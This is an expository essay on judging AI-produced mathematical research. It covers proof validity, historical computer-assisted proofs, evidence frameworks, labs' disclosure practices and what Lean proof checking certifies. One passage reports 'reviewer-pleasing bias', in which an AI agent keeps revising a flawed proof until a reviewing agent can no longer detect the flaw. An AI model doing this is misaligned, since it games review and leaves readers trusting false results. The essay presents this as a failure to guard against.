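# How to Evaluate Claims Produced by AI-Assisted Research and Mathematics

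## What a research claim asserts and how it has been checked

A research claim is a statement its authors present as established, together with their grounds for it. In mathematics the grounds are a proof, in theoretical physics usually a calculation, and in experimental science a set of measurements and their analysis. Few readers redo the work. Most rely on the authors' competence, on journals and their referees, and on colleagues who have examined the claim more closely. AI systems now produce such grounds too, and Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) dates the turning point for mathematics to the summer of 2025. People learned what to trust by judging the work of human authors, and some of the habits they formed work poorly for research produced by AI.

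### Five questions about one small theorem

Asking whether a new result is right combines several questions that can have different answers. A simple theorem can show how these questions differ: for every odd whole number n, n³ − n is a multiple of 24. For example, when n = 5, n³ − n is 120, which is 5 × 24.

n³ − n equals (n − 1) × n × (n + 1), a product of three consecutive numbers. One of any three consecutive numbers is a multiple of 3, so the product is too. When n is odd, n − 1 and n + 1 are consecutive even numbers, so one of them is a multiple of 4 and the product is a multiple of 8. Since 3 and 8 have no common factor greater than 1, the product is then a multiple of 24.

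A derivation is *valid* if each step follows from the premises and earlier steps. The proof above is valid. It would be invalid to conclude that the product is a multiple of 4 × 6 just because it is a multiple of both 4 and 6, since 12 is a multiple of both but not of 24. The theorem would still be true, so testing values of n would not reveal the bad step.

*Support* means that the derivation or measurement establishes the stated claim, not a weaker or different one. Suppose an abstract announces a result for every whole number, but the proof covers only the odd ones. If the result fails at n = 2, the announced claim is false even though every step of the proof is correct. *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI* (2026) lists the ability to tell "whether a proof proves what it says it proves" among the skills that graduate programmes should assess.

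*Novelty* means that nobody already knew the result, or the way of obtaining it. The theorem about 24 is not novel, because it is a familiar exercise. *Importance* means that the result matters to other work or to understanding. A novel result is easy to produce if it doesn't have to be important. For example, for every odd n, the number n³ − n + 24,000,007 leaves a remainder of 7 on division by 24. Very probably nobody has printed this result before, and its proof is only one line longer than that of the theorem about 24, but nobody needs it.

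The *reliability of the method* is how often the process behind a claim gives good results across all the attempts made with it. For example, a program could write a thousand papers, one for each d from 1 to 1,000, each giving a confident proof that n³ − n is a multiple of d for every odd n. At n = 3 the value is 24, so d has to divide 24, and only eight numbers do. The program is therefore wrong 992 times. An author who keeps the paper about 24 and deletes the others will publish a true theorem from a process that is nearly always wrong. The theorem is still true, but a reader who wants to know what to expect from the program's next paper needs to know the total number of attempts, including the failures.

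How much validity matters on its own is disputed. In *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) argue that a proof can have epistemic value without being correct in the strict sense that it could be written out in a formal system, and that being correct in this sense is not enough to give it epistemic value.

### Written proofs, formal proofs and referees

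The argument for 24 is a written proof, which means it is in ordinary mathematical prose for human readers and leaves out steps that a competent reader can supply. For example, it did not explain why one of two neighbouring even numbers must be a multiple of 4. Most working mathematics takes this form. OpenAI's *AI is ready for primetime in math and theoretical physics* (2026) summarises a talk in which the mathematician Terence Tao of UCLA pointed out that such proofs leave room for subtle mistakes.

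A formal proof leaves nothing out. Its author writes it as code in a proof assistant, a program that checks statements and proofs mechanically. Lean is the best known. In Lean the toy theorem looks like this:

```
theorem odd_cube (n : ℤ) (h : Odd n) :
    24 ∣ n ^ 3 - n
```

The first line names the theorem, introduces an integer n (ℤ stands for the integers) and adds the assumption, labelled h, that n is odd. The second line is the conclusion, in which the upright bar means "divides". The proof, also in code, would follow. Mathematicians call writing a statement or proof in such a language formalisation, or autoformalisation when an AI system does it. Small differences in the code matter. Without the assumption in the second pair of brackets, the statement is still well formed, but it now applies to every integer and is false.

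The kernel is the part of the software that accepts or rejects a finished proof, and its designers keep it small so that people can scrutinise it. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) describes the kernel of another proof assistant, HOL Light, as a few hundred lines of code. The logic has ten basic rules of inference and three axioms, and every deduction has to pass through the kernel using only these, however elaborate the tools that found it. A fault elsewhere in the program can therefore waste a user's time without creating a false theorem. Acceptance by a kernel is evidence that the formal text is valid, but it doesn't show that the text means what its author says it means.

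Peer review is an older method that relies on human readers. A journal's editor sends a manuscript to referees, specialists who advise on whether to publish it. They are expected to assess its novelty and importance as well as its argument. Peer review can work very well. Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* recounts that after Andrew Wiles announced his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, a reviewer found a serious flaw that took Wiles another year to repair. But the method depends on someone being able to read the whole proof, and in 1976 mathematicians encountered a proof that nobody could read in full.

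### Proofs that no one could check in full

The four colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that stood for eleven years until Percy Heawood found a fatal error. The proof that Appel and Haken completed in 1976 follows the same plan as Kempe's. The plan is to assume that some maps need five colours, take the smallest such map, and list configurations, at least one of which must occur in any map of that kind. The next step is to show that a map containing any of these configurations could not be the smallest. This contradiction proves the theorem. Kempe thought four configurations were enough, but Appel and Haken needed 1,834, according to *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof* (Cook, 2026), and a computer program checked each one.

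In *Proofs Versus Experiments*, Secco and Pereira (2017) retell Appel's recollection of an early public presentation. Listeners over forty could not believe that a proof by computer was correct, while those under forty could not believe that a proof with 700 pages of hand calculation was correct.

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the computer-assisted proof of the four colour theorem required a change in the concept of proof. He wrote that mathematicians expect a proof to be convincing, formalisable and surveyable, where surveyable means that a person can look it over and check it. The new proof convinced people and was formalisable, but nobody could survey it in a lifetime. A report that a computer had run and produced a certain output replaced part of the reasoning a reader would have followed, and confidence in computers rests on experience with them. Tymoczko therefore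 concluded that the theorem was the first mathematical proposition known from experience.

Critics attacked different steps of Tymoczko's argument. Paul Teller replied that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. In Teller's view, a good mathematician's long argument does not become a different kind of thing because I cannot follow it, and neither does a computer's. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker agreed that calculation by machine is partly empirical but denied that this was new, since calculation by hand is too. Secco and Pereira report that Dag Prawitz sided with Tymoczko on how the theorem is known, but added that a computer's report of having found a proof can deserve more trust than a person's. Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, makes the related point that mathematicians already rely on tens of thousands of pages by other people in their ordinary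 work.

The most important distinction for judging claims is Teller's, between whether an argument's steps follow and how sure anyone can be that they do. The first is a fact about the argument. The second depends on who or what has checked it, and Tymoczko was right that this had changed. Confidence in the four-color theorem grew through further checking, including a formal proof in the proof assistant Coq in 2005. Cook observes that everyone now accepts the theorem, but that no proof yet lets a reader see why it is true.

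In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, published the same year as Tymoczko's paper, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued that mathematicians had never gained their confidence in a proof by surveying it. They describe a proof as a message that its author first tries on a colleague and rethinks if the colleague is unconvinced. If the proof survives, it circulates as a draft, then goes to referees and then to a wider public. Readers who believe it restate it in their own terms, generalise it, use it in other proofs and connect it with other fields. After enough of this, the community treats the theorem as established. Most theorems never get that far. They cite an estimate that 200,000 are published each year, most of which are ignored.

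Two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, once announced contradictory results about the same object. They exchanged proofs, but neither group could find a mistake in the other's, although one of the proofs had to be wrong. The Japanese group conceded only when a third team obtained the American result by a different proof. Expert reading had failed to show which proof was invalid, so the mathematicians had to rely on agreement between separate attempts instead.

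De Millo and colleagues were writing mainly about software, and they predicted that formal verification of programs would fail because nobody can read a verification, discuss it or use it elsewhere. Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist who answered them in a *Letter to the Editor*, credits the paper with excellent observations but criticizes its conclusions about verification. Work on the Kepler conjecture later gave some support to both his praise and his criticism.

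Kepler proposed in 1611 that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid in which greengrocers stack fruit, which fills about 74 per cent of it. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998. It reduced the infinitely many possible arrangements to about 5,000 candidates, eliminated them by computer, and came with some 3 gigabytes of code and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed twelve referees, while *Proving the Proof* (Szpiro, 2006) reports that journals usually appoint one to three.

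The referees could not read all the code and its output. They ran consistency checks, reconstructed the thinking behind each step and studied the assumptions built into the programs, holding seminars that lasted whole academic years. In July 2002 they reported that they had found no errors and were 99 per cent certain the proof was correct. The editor, Robert MacPherson, wrote to Hales that the referees could not certify the proof and never would, "because they have run out of energy". He also wondered whether a clearer manuscript would have led to a definite answer. The full proof appeared in 2006, nearly eight years after submission. Press reports had said it would carry an editorial note calling parts of it uncheckable, but according to MathWorld, an online encyclopedia of mathematics, the published version had no such note.

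Hales had by then lost patience with referees. In 2003 he announced a project to formalise the whole proof, including the programs, and it finished in 2014. *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, 2024) estimates that it took about 20 work-years and half a million lines of proof code. The project confirmed the theorem, but the team corrected hundreds of small errors and found a more serious one in the published proof's central estimate, which needed a separate correction. The referees were therefore right to believe the theorem while keeping one per cent of doubt about the argument. Hales and colleagues acknowledge that they formalised a rewritten version, so the formal proof does not vindicate the original text.

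### Why good writing no longer counts for much

Most papers cannot have twelve experts spend four years checking them. The social process begins much faster, with readers deciding whether a proof deserves attention at all, largely from its surface features. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) lists some of these features: the quality of the exposition, whether the author uses techniques in standard ways, how well the argument handles edge cases, and whether the result is plausible given what is already known.

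Such cues were never proof. De Millo and colleagues recall the many elegant but false derivations of Euclid's parallel postulate, and the Kepler manuscript was hard to read but reached a true conclusion. Still, the cues were useful because they correlated with correctness. Tao told Live Science that a poor mathematician would also write poorly and emphasise the wrong things, "but AI has broken that signal." A language model can write like an expert whether or not its argument holds. Tao also said, in The Decoder's *Math genius Terence Tao says that AI still can't "smell" bad math*, that the errors in such proofs are hard to find but, once found, stupid, and of a kind no human would make. If so, a referee's sense of where people usually go wrong is also a less reliable guide.

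*SnapJudge* (2026) tested three detectors of AI-written mathematics on proofs by people and by models. The detectors caught most of the AI proofs that graders judged correct, at rates only a few percentage points lower than for incorrect AI proofs. At a strict setting, they flagged none of the incorrect human proofs. The style the detectors picked up on thus depended heavily on whether a person or a model wrote the proof and very little on whether the proof was correct. Because the study tested programs rather than referees, it supports Tao's point only indirectly.

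Polishing a flawed proof can make the flaw harder to find. *AI co-mathematician* (2026), which describes a system of AI agents that draft mathematics and review one another's drafts, reports a failure it calls reviewer-pleasing bias. An agent that cannot repair a flawed argument keeps revising it to satisfy the reviewer, and sometimes the final text still contains the flaw but the reviewer can no longer detect it. Fluent writing is not evidence against a proof, however. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026), an account of AI-guided work on Banach spaces, finds that recent models have improved in both writing and mathematics, though the improvement is easiest to see in the writing.

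*The Shape of Math To Come* imagines an AI system that writes 100 papers a day, 99 of them correct and worthwhile. All of them come from one source and read equally well, so a reader can't spot the bad one on the surface and has to be equally suspicious of every paper. Checking a paper at the frontier may take nearly as much work as writing it. The essay's conclusion that any error rate above zero makes such a tool unusable for mathematics goes too far, since the human literature has always contained errors and mathematicians build on it daily. They can do so because they have some idea where the errors are likely to be, and because other people tend to find the rest when they use the results. With a hundred AI papers a day, readers would lose that sense of where to look, and new papers would appear faster than people could find the errors by using them.

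The Indian Express reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had released 722 AI-generated manuscripts in a single day. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* holds that referees should not have to find basic gaps that the authors could have found themselves, so whoever submits the work should check it first. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026), a study of an earlier set of the company's results, describes how confidence can then grow through formal checking, reconstruction of the argument by people, independent reuse, and public correction. Apart from formal checking, these steps are similar to those De Millo and colleagues described.

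## Frameworks that judge the parts of a claim separately

Of the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026, some had a Lean proof of the main theorem, some had a Lean proof covering only part of the paper, and others had none. Counting how many were "solved" or "verified" would hide these differences. In *From Solvers to Research*, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) object to single labels for this reason and propose a framework for recording the evidence behind a result. Most of the group is at UCLA, and Tao is one of the senior authors. The framework came from a survey of AI and formal mathematics that covers the literature up to 20 October 2026, and they do not present it as a ranking of systems or results.

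### Four kinds of result

The framework begins with the kind of result under assessment, because success means something different for each.

A *benchmark theorem* is a statement from a fixed test set, and a system succeeds if a proof assistant accepts its proof. A reader also needs to know which version of the benchmark the developers used, how many problems the system attempted, how much searching it did, and whether the statements are sound. Jiang and colleagues cite an audit that mechanically confirmed 398 defects in five Lean benchmarks and their modified copies. The defects included false statements and vacuous ones, which hold only because nothing can satisfy their assumptions. Even on a sound benchmark, a high score does not establish that the system can do research or that it would do as well on other problems.

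A *repository task* is a contribution to a shared collection of formal code, such as a missing proof that other proofs depend on. It succeeds if the code compiles or if the maintainers accept it. Neither outcome shows that the definitions have their intended meaning or that the code is well designed, so a reader also needs the project's tests, conventions and review history.

A *formalisation project* turns a larger piece of mathematics into code across many files, as Hales's team did with the Kepler conjecture. Someone still has to compare the finished code with the original mathematics, list the axioms it relies on, and record how people and machines divided the work. If an AI system took part, the code does not show that the system understood the mathematics by itself, or that it would be as productive on another project.

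An *open research claim* is a manuscript, construction or theorem that its authors present as progress on an unsolved question. It needs the most additional evidence: a search for prior art, expert scrutiny, some outside review, and a record of who did what, how much was formalised and what resources were used. The manuscript alone does not establish who was first, whether the result matters or what AI can do across the field.

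A kernel-checked proof of a modest benchmark theorem can be much better evidence for that theorem than a long manuscript is for the famous conjecture in its title, so these four do not form a ranking by strength of evidence. Moving from benchmarks towards open research mainly adds more things to check.

### Six kinds of evidence and a checklist

Jiang and colleagues then sort the evidence for a result into six dimensions. *Target and specification fidelity* concerns whether the formal statement, or the task the system worked on, preserves the intended problem. For example, one of the OpenAI manuscripts claims that the L-functions it covers, which are relatives of the Riemann zeta function, are never zero where the real part of the input exceeds 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function itself and puts that boundary at 1/2. Reporting the manuscript as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis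 would therefore change the target.

*Correctness and verification scope* covers what somebody checked, with which tool and under which assumptions. Another group of OpenAI results gives bounds on the volumes of convex bodies. According to OpenAI's notes, the Lean code covers selected geometric bounds, including the cases where equality holds, but leaves out a set of inequalities about functions from the same group. Calling the whole group formally verified would therefore be wrong, even if the Lean code is all correct.

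*Workflow and resource disclosure* means naming the models, prompts, tools, computing budget and stopping rules, and reporting what happened to failed attempts. OpenAI reports that its work on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow used about 10,000 AI agents at once, running on an internal model. The agents produced 130 billion tokens (words and word fragments). A mathematician who reads about this result and then opens a public chatbot is using a very different system, and knowing the model's name would not be enough to tell how different.

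*Artifact availability and reproducibility* covers what others can repeat. Jiang and colleagues distinguish rebuilding a formal proof from the released files, rerunning the process that found it, and reconstructing the mathematical argument independently. A lab that keeps its model private can still let outsiders rebuild the proof and reconstruct the argument, but they cannot rerun the search. Anyone citing OpenAI's collection of manuscripts also has to say which edition they read, because on 7 October OpenAI withdrew three of them over a shared sign error that had invalidated a construction they relied on.

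*Human contribution and provenance* records who chose the problem, supplied definitions, picked among branches, corrected mistakes, searched the literature, wrote the paper and accepted responsibility for it. The remaining dimension combines *originality, significance and external review*, none of which a kernel can assess.

To make the framework usable, Jiang and colleagues turn the six dimensions into a checklist of seven fields, which authors either fill in or mark as not applicable. The extra field, outcome accounting, is separate because the number of attempts is relevant to several dimensions. The right-hand column below, which is not part of the original checklist, matches each field to the questions about validity, support, novelty, importance and reliability.

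| Field | What the authors disclose | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Target and fidelity | The exact problem, any formal version of it, known differences between the two, and how somebody compared them | Support |
| Verification scope | The checker, library versions, axioms, trusted components and the precise claims checked | Validity, and support where the check covers only part of the claim |
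| Workflow and resources | Models, settings, prompts, tools, computing, stopping rules and search budgets | Reliability of the method |
| Outcome accounting | Problems attempted, failed or excluded branches, rejections by the checker, and the denominator for any totals | Reliability of the method |
| Artifacts and reproducibility | Where to find the code, logs, proofs, data and build instructions, and what is missing | All five, since it lets others check |
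| Human contribution and responsibility | Important interventions, selection and correction, writing, and who answers for the claim | None directly; it bears on credit |
| Originality and review | Searches for prior art, independent arguments, state of peer review, priority claims and open objections | Novelty and importance |

The match is loose in several places. The checklist records evidence, while the five questions are about the claim itself, so a blank field doesn't mean the answer is no. For example, OpenAI's catalogue listed no Lean proof for its manuscript on a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. This gives readers less reason to believe the theorem, but no reason to think it is false. Jiang and colleagues likewise treat claims that go beyond the available evidence as unestablished rather than rejected.

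Support is also broader than fidelity. The framework was designed for formal mathematics, where the main danger is a mismatch between a problem and its encoding. A physicist can calculate correctly from a model that leaves out the effect in question, and a biologist can measure accurately in a sample too unusual to support a general conclusion. Neither mistake involves a formal encoding, so a reader would have to add them to the first field.

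Putting originality and significance in the same dimension is the weakest part of the scheme. A reader who gives the theorem about n³ − n + 24,000,007 one mark for both has to trade its novelty off against its uselessness. External review differs from both because it is a way of learning about a claim rather than a property of the claim. It seems better to record novelty and importance separately and to note who assessed each.

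### Autonomy is something else again

Announcements of AI results often emphasise how much the system did by itself. *The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026) divides the use of AI in research into five levels. At level 0 the researcher uses ordinary software and no AI. At level 1 a chatbot answers specific questions, and at level 2 an AI tool writes text or code but does not run it. At level 3 an agent carries out one task at a time, running and revising its own code, and the researcher reviews the output before assigning the next task. At level 4 the agent follows a research plan for hours or days while the researcher steers and audits. The longest session in the paper ran for more than 20 hours.

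A higher level does not ensure better results. Zimmer and colleagues warn that even at level 4, researchers need to review the work rigorously to be highly certain of it, and that the agent cannot guarantee its ideas are new. They also expect researchers to mix levels within a single project.

*AutoResearch AI* (2026) has another five-level scale, from L0 to L4, based on who controls the workflow, who carries out the tasks and who has authority to validate the results. The levels describe how people and AI share control and responsibility, and are explicitly not a ranking of what is scientifically desirable. The numbers on the two scales don't correspond. At L2 in *AutoResearch AI*, the AI already carries out substantial parts of the research, while at level 2 in *The Agentic Researcher* it cannot run the code it writes. Readers can therefore learn almost nothing from a press release that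 reports "level 2 autonomy" without naming the scale.

Autonomy and significance need separate grades because either can be high while the other is low. Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia went through 700 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), it helped establish that nine of them already had solutions in obscure papers. Finding those papers was useful, but the solutions weren't new, however independently the agent worked. Conversely, a chatbot at level 1 might suggest the one idea a mathematician needs for an important theorem. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) raises the more general possibility that an AI system following its own sense of what is interesting could produce mathematics that people already know or don't care about.

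The autonomy grade can depend on what counts as part of the work. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* describes Aletheia's calculation of a family of numbers called eigenweights as entirely independent, from understanding the problem to the final calculation. Jiang and colleagues report that people rewrote the material and wrote the introduction. Both descriptions can be accurate if the first doesn't count the writing. This is a good reason to keep a history of interventions and to treat any autonomy level as a summary of what the authors claim.

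### Why a good average can hide a false theorem

Jiang and colleagues call their dimensions "related but non-substitutable", because strength in one does not automatically make up for missing evidence in another. A small example comes from First Proof, a test on research problems that marks correctness and exposition separately. Its leading system passed for correctness on nine problems but earned full marks for exposition on only four.

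An invented example shows the danger of averaging. Suppose a journal marks papers from 0 to 100 on each dimension, with correctness weighted at 25 per cent and each of the others at 15 per cent. Paper A claims to solve a famous open problem and has exemplary records, but one lemma in the middle is false and the rest of the proof depends on it. Paper B correctly proves a small new theorem but has few records.

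| Dimension | Weight | Paper A | Paper B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target and fidelity | 15% | 100 | 100 |
| Correctness | 25% | 0 | 100 |
| Workflow and resources | 15% | 90 | 30 |
| Artifacts and reproducibility | 15% | 100 | 40 |
| Human contribution | 15% | 90 | 60 |
| Originality, significance and review | 15% | 90 | 50 |
| Weighted average | | 70.5 | 67 |

Paper A scores higher, although it proves none of the results it claims and gets zero for correctness. Changing the weights helps only a little. If correctness counts for 28 per cent and the other dimensions share the rest equally, Paper B scores slightly higher, but Paper A still gets about 68. If correctness counts for half, Paper A still gets 47.

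Adding the marks at all is the problem. Paper A got 90 for originality and significance as a solution to a famous problem. Once the lemma fails, the paper contains no such solution, so most of that mark is for a result that doesn't exist. The detailed records and released files may still help somebody find or repair the error, but they don't make the theorem any more likely to be true.

A stricter journal could require a pass on every dimension, say a mark of at least 50. Paper A would then fail, as it should. Paper B would also fail, because it scored 30 for workflow and 40 for artifacts, although its theorem is true and its proof is sound. Assessors' errors also accumulate. If each of six checks wrongly fails a good paper one time in ten, and the mistakes are independent, a good paper passes all six with probability 0.9⁶, or about 53 per cent, so the journal would reject nearly half of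 the good papers it received.

A better rule is to require a paper to pass only on the dimensions that matter for a particular conclusion. To use Paper B's theorem, a reader needs the proof to be correct and the statement to be the intended one, and Paper B passes on both. But it gives too little information about how the authors used the AI system, and how often the system failed, to justify trusting the system with another problem. Jiang and colleagues use their framework similarly. They identify the kind of result, examine the evidence and then limit the conclusion to what that evidence supports.

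### When a single score is useful

Giving separate marks takes a lot of work. Assessing 722 manuscripts on six dimensions requires 4,332 judgements, many of which only specialists can make. An editor with five referees and a week to spare also needs an order in which to read the manuscripts, and separate marks seldom provide one. Suppose two papers have unrelated marks on six dimensions, with no ties. The chance that one of them is ahead on all six is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 32. In the other 31 cases, each paper is better on at least one dimension, so the editor has to decide how much each dimension matters. With a weighted average, the editor makes that decision once and applies the same weights to every paper.

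This trade-off is reasonable for choosing what to read. If the score ranks a paper too high, a referee loses some time but will probably find the problem. A paper ranked too low may wait longer than it deserves, which is a real harm, but a later reader can still recognize its value. The editor can also avoid the mistake in the example by placing any paper with a known false step at the bottom before averaging the scores for the rest.

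Single scores also suit repeated comparisons of the same thing. The share of a fixed problem set that each system proves is easy to understand, and it is hard to manipulate if everyone agrees on the set beforehand. If each system received many separate marks instead, its developer could look at the results and advertise the most flattering one. Jiang and colleagues accept benchmark scores if the statements stay fixed and the developers account for every outcome and declare the budget. They object to comparing, say, a benchmark score with a finished formalisation project as if both measured progress on one scale.

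A score made for sorting is dangerous when readers treat it as a verdict. Paper A's score of 70.5 might justify reading the paper early, since a correct solution would be a major event, but it would be a serious mistake to cite that score as evidence that the theorem is probably true.

### What mathematicians have asked AI labs to disclose

Several groups of mathematicians have made requests that overlap with the checklist. The London Mathematical Society's *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* summarises a 2026 declaration, which recommends that individual researchers disclose their use of AI tools and fulfil two familiar duties of authorship: taking responsibility for the correctness of their results and citing prior work properly.

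In September 2026, the day after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit argued in *A Modest Proposal* that mathematicians who use AI agents should follow the standards of experimental science and describe exactly how they obtained a result, even if they also provide a formal proof. Woit conceded that repeating the process matters less in mathematics, since others can check the proof itself. But he argued that a description would let others adopt the methods and help settle priority disputes, and that journals might reasonably treat a result differently if it came from a prompt amounting to "solve problem X".

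The most detailed requests come from the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) at the Institute for Advanced Study. On 21 September, OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that an internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. OpenAI had approached some mathematicians about joining an external advisory board, but they formed an independent group instead. AGMAI has nine members, including Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten, and has no power over any company's decisions. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) writes that members are unpaid and have signed nothing that limits what they say in public, apart from the obvious confidentiality requirements.

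AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) appeared on 29 September and drew on more than 600 replies to a survey of mathematicians. Its first recommendation is that labs stop testing advanced mathematical problems on private models. The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’* reports the group's concern that the practice could create a two-tier system in which labs advance faster than everyone else. The remaining recommendations are for labs that continue the practice, and they vary with whether anyone understands the result.

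If a mathematician fully understands a paper and takes responsibility for it, AGMAI recommends the usual route of a preprint, journal submission and talks to colleagues. If nobody understands it yet, AGMAI recommends that the AI lab search the literature and cite the sources of related ideas, including ideas that its model rediscovered independently. The lab should also have a model rewrite each proof as a conventional paper, with a friendly introduction and precise theorem statements, and deposit the results in scholarly repositories that no AI lab controls and that record later changes.

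For each result, AGMAI also wants the lab to publish the model's name, the prompts, at least a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. The lab should formalise proofs as far as possible and state clearly what remains unformalised. It should also explain how it came to use AI on the problem. For a large batch of results, it should report how it chose the problems and how many others of comparable difficulty its models failed to solve.

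Together, these requests touch on all seven fields of the checklist, but they differ on responsibility. Jiang and colleagues expect authors to name the people who answer for a claim. AGMAI accepts that a lab may release a proof nobody can yet vouch for, but says the lab should help pay for the work of understanding it. Existing nonprofit institutions would decide how to spend the money, so that labs do not direct the research that follows. This is a sensible response to a situation that ordinary authorship rules don't cover, but a reader still has nobody to ask when a step looks wrong.

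AGMAI does not treat a formal proof as a substitute for this work. Thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry took a similar position at a Harvard summit in October. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that formal proof supplement existing practice and that subject experts guide the construction of formal libraries.

OpenAI said it had drawn on AGMAI's advice when it released its manuscripts on 6 October, and in some respects the release fits the recommendations. Jiang and colleagues note that it describes a common procedure for the vast majority of the results, with an average of three hours of computing per result, and includes abridged summaries of the model's reasoning for a few. The release fell short on readability. In an article for Information Age (2026), Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University,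 writes that a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that as a journal editor he would have binned it.

The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) objected to the release itself and argued that OpenAI had ignored the central premise of AGMAI's advice, the request to stop testing advanced problems on internal models. That request does come first in AGMAI's text, and OpenAI did not follow it. But AGMAI wrote its other recommendations for labs that reject this request, so such a lab can still do well or badly on them.

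OpenAI disclosed far less about a result it announced on 26 October. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, the company said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework physicists use to describe the universe, exists in the strict mathematical sense. It withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced the proof is correct before releasing it, an understandable precaution after the withdrawals earlier that month. AGMAI had asked labs to release significant results as soon as possible. Until the proof appears, outsiders cannot check any field of the checklist for themselves, and the claim remains unestablished.

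## What a proof assistant certifies

Once the files of a Lean proof are public, anyone with a computer can recheck them, even without enough mathematics to follow the proof. Few readers can check a written proof themselves. But what a recheck shows depends on exactly what the software checked, and a file can pass Lean's ordinary checks without proving the theorem its author announced.

### From a statement to a verdict

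The theorem odd_cube illustrates the stages of a formal check. It states that n³ − n is a multiple of 24 for every odd integer n. The author first writes the *statement*, and Lean fills in whatever the author left implicit, for example that n is an integer, so the minus sign means integer subtraction.

The symbols in the statement need *definitions*. Many of these come from Mathlib, a large library of formal mathematics that Lean users maintain together. In Mathlib, "Odd n" means that n = 2k + 1 for some k. The author only has to import the library to use these definitions, but the meaning of the theorem depends on them.

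The next part is the *proof script*, a list of instructions called tactics. A script for odd_cube could replace n with 2k + 1 and use an algebra tactic to rewrite n³ − n as 4 × k(k + 1)(2k + 1). It would then have to show that k(k + 1)(2k + 1) is a multiple of 6, which it could do by checking the six possible remainders when k is divided by 6.

Running the script produces a *proof term*, a single expression in Lean's core language that spells out every inference. Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type, just as 5 is an object of the type "integer". The kernel checks that the term is well formed, works out its type, and accepts the proof if that type matches the statement.

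Because of this last step, nobody has to trust the script or, as Lean's reference manual notes, the tactics it uses. Nobody has to trust a language model that writes the script, either. The model can guess, and a wrong guess will normally produce an error message instead of a theorem.

When the kernel accepts a proof, the editor shows two blue ticks beside the theorem. According to Lean's instructions for validating proofs, the ticks mean that the proof follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. So when the kernel accepts odd_cube, it establishes that this formal statement can be derived from these axioms and definitions in this version of the software.

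### What a reader still has to trust

Each part of that conclusion depends on something that could be wrong, and each calls for a different audit.

| What a reader trusts | What could go wrong | How to audit it |
|---|---|---|
| The kernel | A bug makes it accept an invalid proof term | Recheck the proof with a kernel that other people wrote independently |
| The axioms | The proof relies on an assumption nobody has justified | List every axiom the theorem depends on |
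| The definitions | A familiar symbol has an unfamiliar meaning | Compare the statement, and everything it uses, with a fixed target |
| The compiler, if the proof uses it | A compiled program gives a wrong answer, which the proof takes on trust | Look for the axiom that records its use, or forbid it |
| The library and software version | A definition has changed, or the version has a known bug | Record the exact version, and recheck the proof on a current one |

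Definitions can mislead even when the kernel works correctly. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) gives a two-line example. The first line redefines the plus sign on natural numbers as multiplication, and the second proves that 1 + 0 = 0. The proof is valid because 1 × 0 is 0. It passes Lean's build, a second run through the kernel and a listing of its axioms. A user who prints the theorem in Lean will see "1 + 0 = 0".

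The remedy is to settle the exact statement before anyone tries to prove it. Lean's *Comparator* checks proofs from untrusted sources. The user supplies a trusted file with the intended statement, and the prover supplies a second file with a proof. According to the instructions reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, Comparator builds the untrusted file in a sandbox, confirms that everything the statement uses is the same in both files and that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and then runs the proof through the kernel again. The altered plus sign would fail the comparison of definitions. The user still has to write the trusted file correctly.

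The compiler matters because Lean is also a programming language, and some statements are easiest to settle by running a program. The tactic native_decide compiles a program, runs it and takes its answer as proof. The kernel doesn't repeat the calculation. It relies on an axiom that amounts to assuming the compiled program gave the right answer. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) points out that this means trusting the whole compiler as well as the small kernel. It also notes that bugs in compiled code have already led to proofs of False, a statement that should have no proof and from which every other statement follows.

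Versions matter because Lean and Mathlib change constantly. For example, the original ProofNet benchmark spelled out what a perfect set is because Mathlib had no definition of one at the time. A later edition uses the definition that Mathlib has since added. A mathematician would treat the two as interchangeable, but Lean requires a proof that they are equivalent before one can replace the other.

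### A placeholder that proves everything

A Lean user who hasn't finished a proof can write `sorry` in place of the missing part. Lean then uses an axiom called `sorryAx`, which supplies a proof of any statement. *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026) explains that the kernel accepts terms containing `sorryAx` because it does not distinguish justified axioms from placeholders. If an author writes `sorry` as the whole proof of `odd_cube`, the file compiles with only a warning, even if the theorem is made false by leaving out the assumption that n is odd.

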